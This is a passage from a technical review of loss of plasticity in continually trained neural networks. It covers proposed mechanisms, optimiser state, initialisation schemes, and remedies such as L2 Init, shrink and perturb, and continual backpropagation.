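$$f_i(x) = \phi(x) + \alpha_i\,x\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = \cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{|\phi'(x)|}{L}\right),$$

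where $\phi$ is an ordinary activation function, $L$ is its steepest slope and $\alpha_i$ is a number the unit learns. Backpropagation treats $g$ as a constant. Where $\phi$ is flat, $g$ equals one and the unit gains an extra slope of $\alpha_i$. Where $\phi$ is steepest, $g$ is zero and nothing changes. With ReLU, this produces a leaky ReLU whose negative slope each unit learns for itself.

The researchers trained small networks with SGD on five sequences of tasks: permuted digits, random labels for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, and CIFAR-100 classes arriving five at a time. AdaLin networks and deep linear networks kept their plasticity on all five, although the weight norm rose steadily in both. The norm also rose on every sequence in ordinary ReLU networks, but they lost plasticity on only three.

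Weight growth alone is therefore not enough to cause plasticity loss. It may still contribute, since the researchers measured the norms without changing them, and the linear networks might have learned better with smaller weights. The linear networks also fitted the data less well than the other networks because they can represent fewer functions. When trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, they preserved their training accuracy but became less accurate on unseen images, so they maintained trainability but not generalisation.

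Two other measures did not track plasticity in the same experiments. Networks with CReLU had the highest feature rank on every sequence, yet on CIFAR-100 their accuracy fell almost to chance after about ten tasks. In ReLU networks, the sign entropy of the units dropped steeply even on sequences where the networks lost no plasticity.

Variants of AdaLin provide more direct evidence because they change only the activation function. When all units in a layer shared one value of $\alpha$, networks lost much of their plasticity on both random-label sequences. When the researchers removed $g$, so that the linear part was added everywhere, a network with GELU lost plasticity on random-label MNIST. Extra slope seems to help mainly where a unit lacks it, which supports the view that units need to pass gradients.

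### Several mechanisms

If no single property explains every case of plasticity loss, several may each explain some. Lyle and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 and named three main mechanisms: shifts in the preactivations, growth of the weights, and regression targets with a large mean. They call two mechanisms independent if, on at least one learning problem, the second still causes a loss of plasticity after the first is completely removed. Mechanisms that are independent in this sense may still affect each other. For example, dead units can stop weights from growing.

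Their evidence comes from cases where a single remedy failed. A convolutional network with layer normalisation but no control of the weight norm lost plasticity over a long series of tasks, and adding an L2 penalty prevented this. The researchers also trained networks on photographs from wildlife cameras, switching to a new location every 2,000 steps. A network with only the L2 penalty got worse at fitting new locations, while one that also had layer normalisation did not. Large regression targets impaired later learning even in networks with layer normalisation.

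These results show that one remedy is not enough, but they show less clearly what the second one repairs. The failure of L2 alone on the photographs does not prove that preactivation shift was the remaining problem, because layer normalisation affects more than the preactivations.

### Combining layer normalisation with weight decay

Lyle and colleagues looked for the best remedy for each mechanism separately and then combined those remedies, so they didn't have to test every combination. For classification, they chose layer normalisation with a small L2 penalty, the combination that had kept accuracy rising on the 20-task CIFAR-10 sequences. It worked whether the changes affected all the images, a random half of them, or the same subset each time, and also when new classes kept arriving.

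In a longer test, they replaced the random labels 200 times and trained for 200,000 steps on each set, or 40 million steps in all. Fully connected networks with both remedies still reached nearly 100% accuracy at the end. In convolutional networks, the original penalty of $10^{-5}$ lowered accuracy somewhat, and a penalty a tenth as large avoided most of that drop. On the wildlife photographs, networks with layer normalisation outperformed a network that the researchers reinitialised whenever the location changed.

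Agents that predict rewards needed a third remedy, two-hot encoding of their outputs, because their targets have a large mean. Over 500,000 steps, agents without any of the remedies fell to chance on the probe tasks. Adding layer normalisation, an L2 penalty and two-hot encoding greatly improved their performance, and some agents ended up more plastic than they had started. When an agent predicted only its immediate reward, however, the encoding could make its outputs so confident that the loss jumped at the start of a new task. Label smoothing, which mixes a little uniform probability into the targets, solved this problem.

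The combination failed on Atari games, where L2 penalties and batch normalisation interfered with learning. Layer normalisation alone gave two agents modest but consistent gains across 57 Atari games, and it also helped on most of 28 simulated control tasks. In Seaquest, the one game whose weights the researchers examined closely, the weight norm grew slowly and stayed several orders of magnitude below the level that had caused trouble in image classification. An L2 penalty of $10^{-7}$ slowed this growth but neither raised nor lowered scores. This fits the account, since limiting weight growth can't help much where the weights have not grown enough to do harm.

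Layer normalisation with L2 also failed on permuted digits when other researchers compared it with L2-ER, so the list of mechanisms may be incomplete. An open-ended list is hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any new failure to an unnamed mechanism. Its most useful prediction is that treating several known mechanisms together should preserve plasticity on more problems than treating any one alone. The classification results support this prediction, but the Atari results limit how widely it applies.

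### What the optimiser carries over

All these explanations look for the cause in the network, but part of the difference may lie in the optimiser. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m_t$ of the gradient for each weight and a running average $\hat v_t$ of its square. It changes the weight by

$$u_t = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t + \bar\epsilon} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ and $\bar\epsilon$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. By default, $\hat m_t$ keeps 90% of its value at each step and $\hat v_t$ keeps 99.9%, so $\hat v_t$ takes far longer to notice a change.

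Suppose a network has fitted its task and its gradients are close to zero. The labels then change, and the gradient for one weight jumps to 1 and stays there. A steady gradient would normally produce an Adam step equal to the learning rate. But after 12 steps, $\hat m_t$ has reached 0.72 and $\hat v_t$ only 0.012, so the step is about 6.6 times the learning rate. After 100 steps it is still 3.2 times the learning rate.

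In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, then repeatedly replaced the labels. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged. Most of the units died, and the network failed on a task that a newly initialised network could learn perfectly.

The solution was to make $\hat v_t$ keep only 90% of its value at each step and to raise $\bar\epsilon$ from zero to 0.001. In the example above, both averages then rise at the same rate, so the step never exceeds the learning rate. The larger $\bar\epsilon$ also prevents tiny gradients from producing full-sized steps at the end of a task. Lyle and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning researchers had long used an unusually large $\epsilon$, apparently because they had found from experience that it keeps training stable.

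Stale averages cannot explain every loss of plasticity. The ReLU networks in the AdaLin experiments lost plasticity with SGD, which keeps no average of squared gradients. Resetting only the optimiser did not preserve plasticity in the 2023 comparison of remedies. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports that later tasks became mildly harder to fit during sequential fine-tuning, even when the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule were reset at every change of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found plasticity loss in language models trained on unchanging data, where no sudden switch makes the averages stale.

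Swapping optimiser states between networks shows more precisely what the optimiser contributes. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to reconstruct two noisy signals. The networks in each pair had different training histories but favoured the same signal to the same degree. The researchers then gave both networks ten identical updates favouring the other signal. On a scale from −1 to 1 for relative accuracy on the two signals, the first network shifted 0.197 further than the second. When the researchers swapped only the optimisers' averages of squared gradients and left the weights in place, the second network instead shifted 0.127 further than the first. Swapping the averages of the gradients themselves had little effect.

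The advantage peaked after 10 to 20 updates and had vanished by update 500. When Takahashi and colleagues reset Adam or switched to SGD, a smaller difference appeared by update 50, so the weights also contributed to the effect. They did not compare either network with a fresh one, so their experiment concerns the speed of adaptation rather than plasticity loss itself. It shows that two networks with the same weights can initially respond differently to a new task, so any comparison of weights has to control for the optimiser state.

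### Training history and current state

If the future data and random choices are fixed, a network's past training can affect its future learning only through its current weights and optimiser state. But researchers measure only a summary of that state, and a record of past training might reveal something the summary misses. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (Hofmann and Mäder, October 2026) tested this by training small ReLU networks on 12 short tasks and then on a common final task. The 12 tasks cycled through three targets, used a new target each time, or alternated between targets that agreed with the final one and targets that conflicted with it.

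At four points during the final task, the researchers trained a copy of each network on new tasks for 100 steps, with a fresh optimiser, and recorded how quickly the loss fell. A statistical model predicted this speed from 748 measurements of the current network, including its weight norms, ranks, unit activity and gradients, and the effect of one trial update. Adding a compact record of the network's training history raised the prediction error by 21%, with a 90% interval from an 8% decrease to a 92% increase. This interval excludes the 10% improvement that the researchers had required in advance.

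The test used only six histories, and Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take at least about 200. History did help them predict further ahead. In a second experiment, with 1,560 training runs of up to 240 epochs, they forecast each run's final error. After 12 epochs, a forecast based on the run's history was 30% more accurate than one based only on the current validation error, but after 48 epochs it had no detectable advantage.

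These results mildly support looking for plasticity in the network's current state, as all four views do. They do not favour any one view, because the successful model used hundreds of measurements and the researchers do not suggest that a few would be enough.

### Changing one property at a time

To decide between the views, researchers would have to change one property while holding the others fixed, in both fresh and aged networks. If the property affects plasticity, giving an aged network the value found in a fresh one should restore its ability to learn, and giving a fresh network the aged value should impair it.

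Some existing experiments come close to isolating a single property. To check that their 100-step test was sensitive enough to detect a known change, Hofmann and Mäder multiplied a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by $\gamma$ and divided its outgoing weights by $\gamma$. The network still computes the same function, and the unit is active on the same inputs. But with $\gamma = 1/8$, the incoming weights are an eighth as large and their gradients eight times larger, so a step of plain gradient descent changes them 64 times as much relative to their size. The outgoing weights change only 1/64 as much relative to theirs. Rescaling a quarter of the units altered how the networks learned new tasks, and stronger rescaling altered it more. The scale of the weights therefore matters even when unit activity stays the same, although the rescaling also changes the singular values and the curvature.

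Lyle and colleagues replaced every weight in a fresh network with its absolute value, which left the norm of the weights unchanged but linearised every unit in the second layer. The network did not learn within 2,000 steps, so small weights are not enough for plasticity. The linearised units may not be why it failed, though, because making all the weights positive also produces one dominant singular value. In a Gaussian layer of 512 by 512 weights, this value is about nine times the previous largest.

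Nakatsuka and Kubo hold the most fixed when they exchange activation slopes between two networks. If $z_0$ is a unit's preactivation at the moment of the exchange, and $o$ is the difference between the donor's preactivation and $z_0$, the unit's new output is

$$\phi(z_0) + \phi(z + o) - \phi(z_0 + o).$$

At $z = z_0$ this equals the old output $\phi(z_0)$, and the weights and the loss are also unchanged, but the slope is now the donor's slope, $\phi'(z_0 + o)$.

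This exchange can test whether two of the proposed causes, weight growth and flattened slopes, are connected. On random-label MNIST, an ELU network with capped weight norms reached 80.8% accuracy on the next task with its own slopes, but only 19.7% with those of an uncapped network. The uncapped network improved from 16.9% to 84.6% with the capped network's slopes. Weight growth may therefore harm this network by flattening its slopes, though Nakatsuka and Kubo caution that the exchange does not measure how much of the cap's benefit comes from its effect on the slopes. Larger steps alone did not explain the benefit of restoring early slopes. When the researchers raised the learning rate to match the larger gradients or updates, the networks did worse than those with restored slopes in all six comparisons.

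A decisive experiment would extend such exchanges to the other properties. For example, researchers could give a fresh layer the relative singular values of an aged one, keep the fresh layer's norm and singular directions, and adjust the biases so that each unit stays active on the same share of inputs. They could exchange norms and slopes in separate trials, and then together. Each trial would need the same optimiser state and its own tuned learning rate; otherwise, a change in step size could be mistaken for a change in plasticity. The trials would also have to cover several activation functions and kinds of task, because the effect of the norm cap varied so much.

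The weights, activation functions and data together determine the shape of the loss surface, so researchers cannot change that shape on its own. They could instead test its role by constructing networks with different kinds of damage but the same neural tangent kernel and the same errors on a new task. The first small training step would change these networks' predictions in the same way. If some of them then learned much faster than others, the local shape of the surface would not be enough to explain plasticity.

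## Whether a different choice of initial weights delays the loss of plasticity

Many initialisation schemes help a network learn its first task. The simplest way to test whether any of them also leaves it more plastic at task 500 would be to change only the distribution of the initial weights and then train the network on hundreds of tasks.

A fair test of whether an initialisation scheme delays the loss of plasticity would report accuracy over the whole sequence of tasks as well as the size of the decline. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% over a long sequence with scheme A, and from 82% to 79% with scheme B. Scheme B loses less plasticity, but scheme A is more accurate throughout. The test would also compare each trained network with a fresh one from the same scheme, and tune the learning rate separately for each scheme, since larger weights often need a different rate.

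### Why the effect may not last

An initialisation scheme sets the weights once, and ordinary training does nothing to restore their initial values. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore suggest that continual-learning methods may benefit from preserving the useful properties of the initial weights.

A difference in starting scale can fade during training. If two normalised layers have weights with norms of 10 and 20, and every update has length 0.1 and is perpendicular to the weights, then each step adds 0.01 to both squared norms. After 30,000 steps the norms are 20 and 26.5, and after a million steps they are 100.5 and 102. The second layer starts with half the effective learning rate of the first, but after a million steps the two rates are almost the same.

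Weight decay removes the starting weights even more directly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, it multiplies the weights by 0.9999 at each step, so only about 5% of the original matrix remains after 30,000 steps. The initial weights may still have an indirect influence because they affected the early updates.

Experiments confirm that good initial weights do not by themselves prevent the loss of plasticity. The standard agent that Rosseau and colleagues trained on miniature Atari games started from orthogonal weights scaled by $\sqrt{2}$ and still lost its ability to learn. The unmodified networks of Kumar and colleagues started from small uniform weights, and on all five benchmarks they either lost plasticity or performed poorly. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which initialisation preserves plasticity longer.

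Units can also become inactive from many different initial weights. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In layers without skip connections, units ended up active on fewer than half of the inputs, and this share tended to be lower in layers closer to the output. Their analysis of a single ReLU unit indicates that dying units can learn slowly regardless of how the weights are initialised.

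### How initial scale affects the distance weights travel

The best argument that the starting distribution matters is that it affects how far training moves the weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights and its output for an input of 1 is $w_1w_2$. Both weights start at $a$, and training must raise the output by 1. Under gradient descent with small steps, the weights stay equal, so each must reach $\sqrt{a^2+1}$. If $a = 0.1$, each weight grows tenfold, to 1.005, but if $a = 10$, each grows by only 0.5%, to 10.05.

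The neural tangent kernel of this network is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. It rises from 0.02 to 2.02 in the network with small weights, but only from 200 to 202 in the one with large weights. Researchers call training lazy when the kernel and internal features hardly change, and rich when they change substantially. According to *From Lazy to Rich* and *Get rich quick*, both from 2024, training in larger networks also tends to be lazy when the initial scale is large and rich when it is small.

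The relative size of the weights in different layers also affects how much the kernel changes during training. If the two weights start at 0 and 10, the output can rise by 1 when the first weight moves to about 0.1 and the second barely moves, which changes the kernel by only 0.02%. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reports that differences in weight size between layers can make training lazy even when the overall scale is small. *Get rich quick* (2024) also finds that this relative scale can move a network between the lazy and rich regimes.

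A lazy network might stay plastic for longer because it remains close to its initial weights, where learning was easy. But it also learns fewer features suited to its data. *The Importance of Being Lazy* measures this trade-off in residual networks, using a parameter that changes the scale of the output and adjusts the learning rate to match. When the networks were trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, richer training always lowered the error. When the classes arrived in successive tasks, the final average error across tasks was lowest at an intermediate setting of about 0.1, where 0 is fully lazy and 1 is fully rich. Above that setting, forgetting rose sharply.

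These experiments did not vary the distribution of the weights, and the final error mostly reflects how much the networks forgot. They also suggest that networks become less lazy as they train, because longer training and larger learning rates changed the kernel more. A network whose weights change only slightly on each task could still end up far from its initial weights after 500 tasks.

There is good evidence that initial weights can affect more than a network's first task, though it concerns forgetting rather than the ability to learn. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imbalance between the initial weights of different layers can encourage units to specialise. Specialisation changes how forgetting depends on the similarity of two tasks, and it improves a common method for protecting old knowledge.

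### Comparisons of standard schemes

Most comparisons of initialisation schemes use a single fixed dataset. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares Xavier and Kaiming weights in ReLU networks over ten runs. Training loss fell faster and training accuracy was higher with Kaiming weights, but validation accuracy was only equal or slightly better. In *Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025), a standard residual network with batch normalisation reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 60,000 steps from Xavier weights (77.43%) and Kaiming weights (77.78%). Neither study changed the task during training.

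Very few studies compare initialisation schemes over long sequences of tasks. None from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the whole network's initialisation scheme and nothing else. The closest comparison is in an appendix to Kumar and colleagues' 2023 paper, which tests five standard schemes. The table shows what each scheme gives for a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

| Scheme | Distribution of weights | Standard deviation | Biases |
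|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | Uniform, −0.100 to 0.100 | 0.058 | Random |
| Xavier uniform | Uniform, −0.173 to 0.173 | 0.100 | Zero |
| Xavier normal | Gaussian | 0.100 | Zero |
| Kaiming uniform | Uniform, −0.245 to 0.245 | 0.141 | Zero |
| Kaiming normal | Gaussian | 0.141 | Zero |

PyTorch, a widely used programming library, by default sets initial weights with the old uniform rule that Glorot and Bengio set out to improve. These weights have a sixth of the variance of Kaiming weights.

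Kumar and colleagues trained networks initialised with each scheme, using Adam and L2 Init, their penalty on distance from the initial weights. They used permuted digits, random-label CIFAR-10 and 5+1 CIFAR, which had 500, 50 and 30 tasks respectively in their main experiments. L2 Init reduced the loss of plasticity with all five schemes, and the networks performed best with the PyTorch default.

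The researchers also ran the schemes without L2 Init, but only for the first five tasks of a sequence. On random-label CIFAR-10, the PyTorch default did worse than the other four schemes. They call these results inconclusive. Little plasticity had been lost after five tasks, so the runs can't show whether any scheme delays the loss.

The change in the default's ranking is still informative. The L2 Init penalty keeps pulling the network toward its initial weights, so the choice of scheme matters throughout training. Weights that give a slow start may still be good to return to. Rosseau and colleagues make the related argument that L2 Init promotes dynamical isometry if the initial weights are orthogonal. But the default differs from the other schemes in both its biases and its scale, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

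The missing experiment would take little computing time. Kumar and colleagues report that one run of their permuted-digit benchmark took ten minutes without a graphics processor. Testing five initialisation schemes with ten random seeds each would therefore take about eight hours on a single processor core, plus the time to tune the learning rates. Dohare and colleagues tested whether loss of plasticity persists across a wide range of hyperparameters, optimisers, network sizes and activation functions, but they do not mention the distribution of initial weights in their summary of these tests.

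### Larger or lower-rank orthogonal weights

Chung and colleagues gave fresh networks large weights and low rank, two properties that researchers often find in networks that have lost plasticity. They trained each altered agent on one of the 19 MetaWorld robot-arm tasks from their main experiments, with five random seeds per task.

To test large initial weights, they multiplied an orthogonal matrix by up to 8 instead of the usual $\sqrt{2}$. This made the weights up to 5.7 times larger, which covers the range of norms typically seen during training, but it had little effect on success rates.

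The larger weights did surprisingly well. The standard agent uses tanh units in layers of 64. If the inputs to such a layer are close to −1 or 1, a scale of 8 gives preactivations with a typical size of 8. Only about a fifth would lie between −2 and 2, and outside that range the slope of tanh is below about 0.07. The agents evidently learned despite starting with many nearly saturated units.

The test also separates scale from the spread of singular values, because multiplying an orthogonal matrix by 8 leaves all its singular values equal. It is therefore evidence against the idea that large weights are harmful by themselves, at least in a small network learning one task. It is weaker evidence about aged networks, in which a few singular values have usually grown much more than the rest.

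To test the effect of low-rank initial weights, Chung and colleagues projected each unit's initial weights onto a random subspace and then restored their original length, with a tiny random variation so that no two units were identical. Agents did best when the subspace had an intermediate number of dimensions.

This seems to conflict with their finding that Parseval regularisation works best when it keeps the rank as high as possible. They suggest that high rank may help more when it lasts throughout training than when it exists only at the start. The type of low rank may also matter, because a random subspace has no relation to the task, whereas training on earlier tasks may leave a network with the directions that those tasks needed but the next one does not.

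Tests on single tasks cannot show whether a change in the initial weights delays the loss of plasticity. A scale that makes no difference on the first task could still affect how quickly units saturate over the next 50, and a rank that speeds up early learning could have no effect by the tenth task. The standard agent was also able to learn all 19 tasks without help, so the tests may miss problems that appear only on harder tasks.

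They also compared initial scales of 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ with Parseval regularisation switched on, and found no significant difference. Because the penalty controls the weights throughout training, this result does not isolate the effect of initialisation either. They caution that the scale may matter more in networks deeper than the three-layer ones they used.

### Asymmetric weights for units that start dead

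Some initialisation schemes target a specific failure. In 2019, Lu and colleagues studied ReLU networks that are "born dead", meaning they give the same output for every input before training begins. According to *Farkas layers* (2019), they found that symmetric weight distributions make this more likely and proposed asymmetric ones instead.

Deep, narrow networks are the most likely to be born dead. With symmetric weights and no biases, each unit has an even chance of being inactive for a given input. In a layer of two units, both are inactive a quarter of the time, which blocks the signal. The chance that an input gets through ten such layers is $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 6%. In a layer of 100 units, the chance that all are inactive is a negligible $1/2^{100}$. The networks in most plasticity experiments are therefore wide enough to avoid this problem.

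Asymmetric initialisation makes positive preactivations more likely. *Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network* (2023) implements it with the Beta(2,1) distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of two thirds. But skewing weights towards positive values also makes units respond alike. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) finds that in a deep network with asymmetric initialisation, the internal responses to different inputs always converge. It proposes adding negative correlations between the weights, which allows the network to keep these responses distinct if the weight variance is suitable.

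Asymmetric weights might delay later deaths by giving units a margin of safety. Suppose a unit's mean preactivation starts one standard deviation above zero, so the unit is active on 84% of inputs. If training lowers the mean by two standard deviations, the unit is still active on 16% of inputs, whereas a unit that started with a mean of zero would be active on only 2.3%. However, Nakatsuka and Kubo found that the downward push returns with every task, so a fixed margin would eventually run out.

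*The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) distinguishes units that start dead from units that die during training. Loss of plasticity mainly involves units that die during training. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) repeats Lu and colleagues' experiment with a network of ten layers and two units per layer, and points out that asymmetric initialisation cannot reactivate a unit once it has died. These experiments used fixed tasks, and there seems to be no published test of asymmetric initialisation over a long sequence of changing tasks.

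### Sparse weights in streaming reinforcement learning

Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, use sparse initial weights, so each unit starts with few nonzero incoming weights. Their agents learn from each step of experience as it arrives and then discard it. The sparsity is meant to confine each update to a small part of the network, so that learning from one input interferes less with the response to a dissimilar one.

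Elsayed and colleagues expect this benefit early in training, but it may not last, because nothing in ordinary training keeps the connections sparse. The gradient for a weight is the product of its input and the error signal at the unit it feeds. It does not depend on the weight's own value, so a weight that starts at zero can change at the first update.

The researchers tested their agents on a changing task, in which a simulated ant-like robot walked on a floor whose friction switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every two million steps, for 20 million steps in all. They measured the average return over the last quarter of each period. Across 60 runs, this average matched or exceeded its level from the previous period with the same friction, all eight times that a friction level was repeated. Two standard algorithms that learn from stored experience did not show this pattern.

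But the successful agent also used layer normalisation, rescaled inputs and rewards, and an optimiser that limits the size of each update. The researchers do not know how much of its advantage came from these components and how much from learning without stored experience. They removed the components one at a time on ten tasks that did not change, and the effects varied from task to task. They list layer normalisation, input and reward scaling, the optimiser and a mechanism for assigning credit to past actions among the components whose removal reduced performance most, but not sparse initialisation. The long test therefore supports the combination of components, but provides no separate evidence for the initial weights.

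### Learned initial weights

Meta-learning offers a more ambitious approach, in which the initial weights are themselves the result of training. Let $\theta^\tau_t(\theta_0)$ be the weights that a network reaches after $t$ steps on task $\tau$, starting from $\theta_0$. Meta-learning can then search for initial weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L_\tau\left(\theta^\tau_t(\theta_0)\right)\right],$$

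the expected loss after a short period of training. This is close to maximising the plasticity of $\theta_0$ as Rosseau and colleagues define it.

The meta-learning objective rewards fast learning only on the first task after initialisation. To find initial weights that preserve plasticity, researchers would have to start each task from the weights the previous task ended with, and minimise the loss over the whole sequence. On Continual ImageNet, with 2,000 tasks of 3,000 steps each, evaluating a single set of initial weights would take six million gradient steps. There appears to be no published test of whether meta-learned initial weights delay the loss of plasticity over such a sequence.

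A more limited method calculates good starting weights for the output layer alone. Harun and Kanan (2025), in *A Good Start Matters*, took an image network pretrained on ImageNet and taught it five further tasks, each with 73 new classes of scenes. Every new class needs its own output unit, which normally starts with random weights. They instead calculated the weights from the features that the network already produces for the new images:

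$$W = YZ^\top\left(ZZ^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $Z$ are the features of the training images, the columns of $Y$ mark the correct classes, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights. This is the least-squares solution, the set of weights that best predicts the classes from fixed features.

Before any training on the first task, a network with calculated weights classified 48.4% of the new images correctly, compared with 0% for random weights. Harun and Kanan then trained only the output layer, on a mixture of new and old images. Accuracy on the new classes, averaged over the training period, was 57.3% with calculated weights and 49.7% with random ones. The network with calculated weights also reached the same accuracy about five times faster, and accuracy on earlier tasks was almost unchanged. When they trained the upper layers as well, calculated weights raised average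 accuracy on new classes from 51.7% to 59.6%.

Starting weights that contain information about a task can make that task much easier to learn. But five tasks are too few to reveal a gradual loss of plasticity. The method also calculates new output weights whenever new classes arrive, so its benefit does not depend on the network's original weights lasting.

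## Whether to preserve the initial weights, their distribution or a supply of fresh randomness

Researchers have built methods that intervene throughout training to preserve the benefits of initialisation over hundreds of tasks. Some hold a network near its initial weights, some preserve only the distribution those weights came from, and others keep supplying new random weights. Comparing these methods helps to show what a network must retain to stay plastic.

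### Returning to the original weights

L2 Init, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds the squared distance from the initial weights $\theta_0$ to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

Under plain gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, each update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - 2\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t + 2\alpha\lambda\,\theta_0 - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t),$$

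so every step mixes a little of the original weights back in. If the current task depends on a weight, the task gradient resists this pull. If it doesn't, the weight drifts back to where it started. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, points out that the gradients thereby set the strength of the regularisation for each weight. Kumar and colleagues describe the effect as a smooth, implicit reset of weights that have stopped being useful.

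The reset can be slow. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.01, the values they chose for SGD on permuted digits and random-label MNIST, an unused weight takes about 3,500 steps to move halfway back to its initial value. That is the length of between five and six permuted-digit tasks, but only about a ninth of a random-label task.

L2 Init can also revive dead units, because it pulls their weights towards their initial values, at which the units probably responded to some inputs. Ordinary L2 regularisation only rescales the weights of dead units, which generally does not revive them.

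Using Adam, Kumar and colleagues compared seven methods and ordinary training on five problems: permuted digits, random labels for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, 5+1 CIFAR, and a version of Continual ImageNet with 500 short tasks. L2 Init maintained plasticity on all five. It was among the three most accurate methods on each and clearly the best on 5+1 CIFAR. Ordinary L2 regularisation prevented loss of plasticity on permuted digits and Continual ImageNet but did poorly on the other three. When they used SGD instead, the networks lost less plasticity, and layer normalisation did best on 5+1 CIFAR.

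Both penalties kept the weights small, but the effective rank of the features was higher with L2 Init. This is expected, because L2 Init pulls the weights towards their initial matrices, which have full rank, rather than towards matrices of zeros, which have rank zero. Small weights cannot fully explain why a method succeeds, because CReLU and continual backpropagation also succeeded and their networks ended up with surprisingly large weights.

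To test whether the original weights themselves matter, the researchers replaced $\theta_0$ with a new random draw at every step. This variant did much worse on all three problems they tried and lost plasticity on random-label MNIST and 5+1 CIFAR.

The ablation doesn't establish that a network needs its own original weights. The new draws average out to zero, so the variant pulls the weights towards zero, as ordinary L2 regularisation does, and adds some noise. Under plain gradient descent with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.01$, the noise in an unused weight settles at about 1% of the initial standard deviation, although this figure is a rough guide because the experiment used Adam. The variant is therefore close to ordinary L2 regularisation, which had trouble with the same two problems. A fairer test would draw a second set of weights once, before training, and pull the network towards that set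 throughout.

### Keeping only the distribution

A network might not need each weight to stay near its own starting value, as long as the weights as a group keep their original spread. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* introduces a penalty based on this idea, the Wasserstein regulariser. It sorts a layer's current weights and its initial weights by size, then compares the two lists in order:

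$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\theta_{(i)} - \theta_{0,(i)}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\theta_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. Suppose three weights start at −0.10, 0.02 and 0.10, and training changes them to 0.10, −0.10 and 0.02. L2 Init penalises all three changes. The Wasserstein penalty is zero, because the same three values are still present.

In the researchers' experiments, networks with this penalty moved further from their initial weights than networks with other regularisers, but they kept their directions of curvature. They also needed fewer iterations per task and reached a lower error. This is good evidence that a network can stay plastic without staying close to the particular weights it started with.

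But the distribution of individual weights cannot be sufficient in general, because it ignores how the weights are arranged. Sorting all the weights in a large square Gaussian layer and refilling the matrix one column at a time, from smallest to largest, leaves the Wasserstein penalty at zero. If each row holds one unit's incoming weights, however, the units are now nearly identical, and the effective rank of the matrix is close to one. The penalty's success suggests that training did not push the weights into such an arrangement on the problems tested.

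### Shrinking all the weights and adding noise

Shrink and perturb, which Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams proposed in 2020, multiplies every weight by a factor $p$ just below one and adds random noise. It can run only when the task changes or after every gradient step, in which case the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = p\left(\theta_t - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)\right) + \sigma\varepsilon_t.$$

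The noise $\varepsilon_t$ comes from the initial distribution, and $\sigma$ sets its size.

Repeated small amounts of noise can add up to a complete redraw. If a weight receives no gradient, its standard deviation settles at $\sigma/\sqrt{1-p^2}$ times the initial one. This is about 71% for $p = 0.9999$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the values that Kumar and colleagues selected for SGD on permuted digits. Such a weight gradually loses its trained value and becomes close to a fresh one. The ablation of L2 Init used far less noise, which is another reason not to read it as evidence against randomness.

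In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, shrink and perturb reduced plasticity loss on all five problems but was consistently less accurate than L2 Init. Dohare and colleagues found that it almost eliminated plasticity loss on permuted digits, but only within a narrow range of noise levels. Too little noise had no effect, and too much made plasticity loss worse. The method disturbs all weights, so noise strong enough to renew useless ones can also damage useful ones.

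### Replacing the units that contribute least

Selective methods avoid this damage by replacing only units that seem to do little. ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, periodically computes every unit's dormancy score on a batch of data. If a unit scores at or below a threshold, ReDo gives it new incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, makes smaller and more frequent replacements. It keeps a running utility for each hidden unit:

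$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ is its outgoing weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit has low utility if its output is small or if later units give it little weight. After each ordinary gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates its utility.
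2. It counts the mature units, meaning those whose age exceeds the maturity threshold $m$.
3. It multiplies this count by the replacement rate $\rho$ and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds one, it selects the mature unit with the lowest utility, draws new incoming weights for it from the initial distribution, and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
5. It resets that unit's age and utility to zero and subtracts one from the total.

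Zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already computes. They also give it a utility of zero, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm might replace it again immediately. The threshold was 100 steps on Continual ImageNet and 1,000 on CIFAR-100. With 512 units and a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$, the running count of units to replace grows by 0.00512 per step, so the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 steps.

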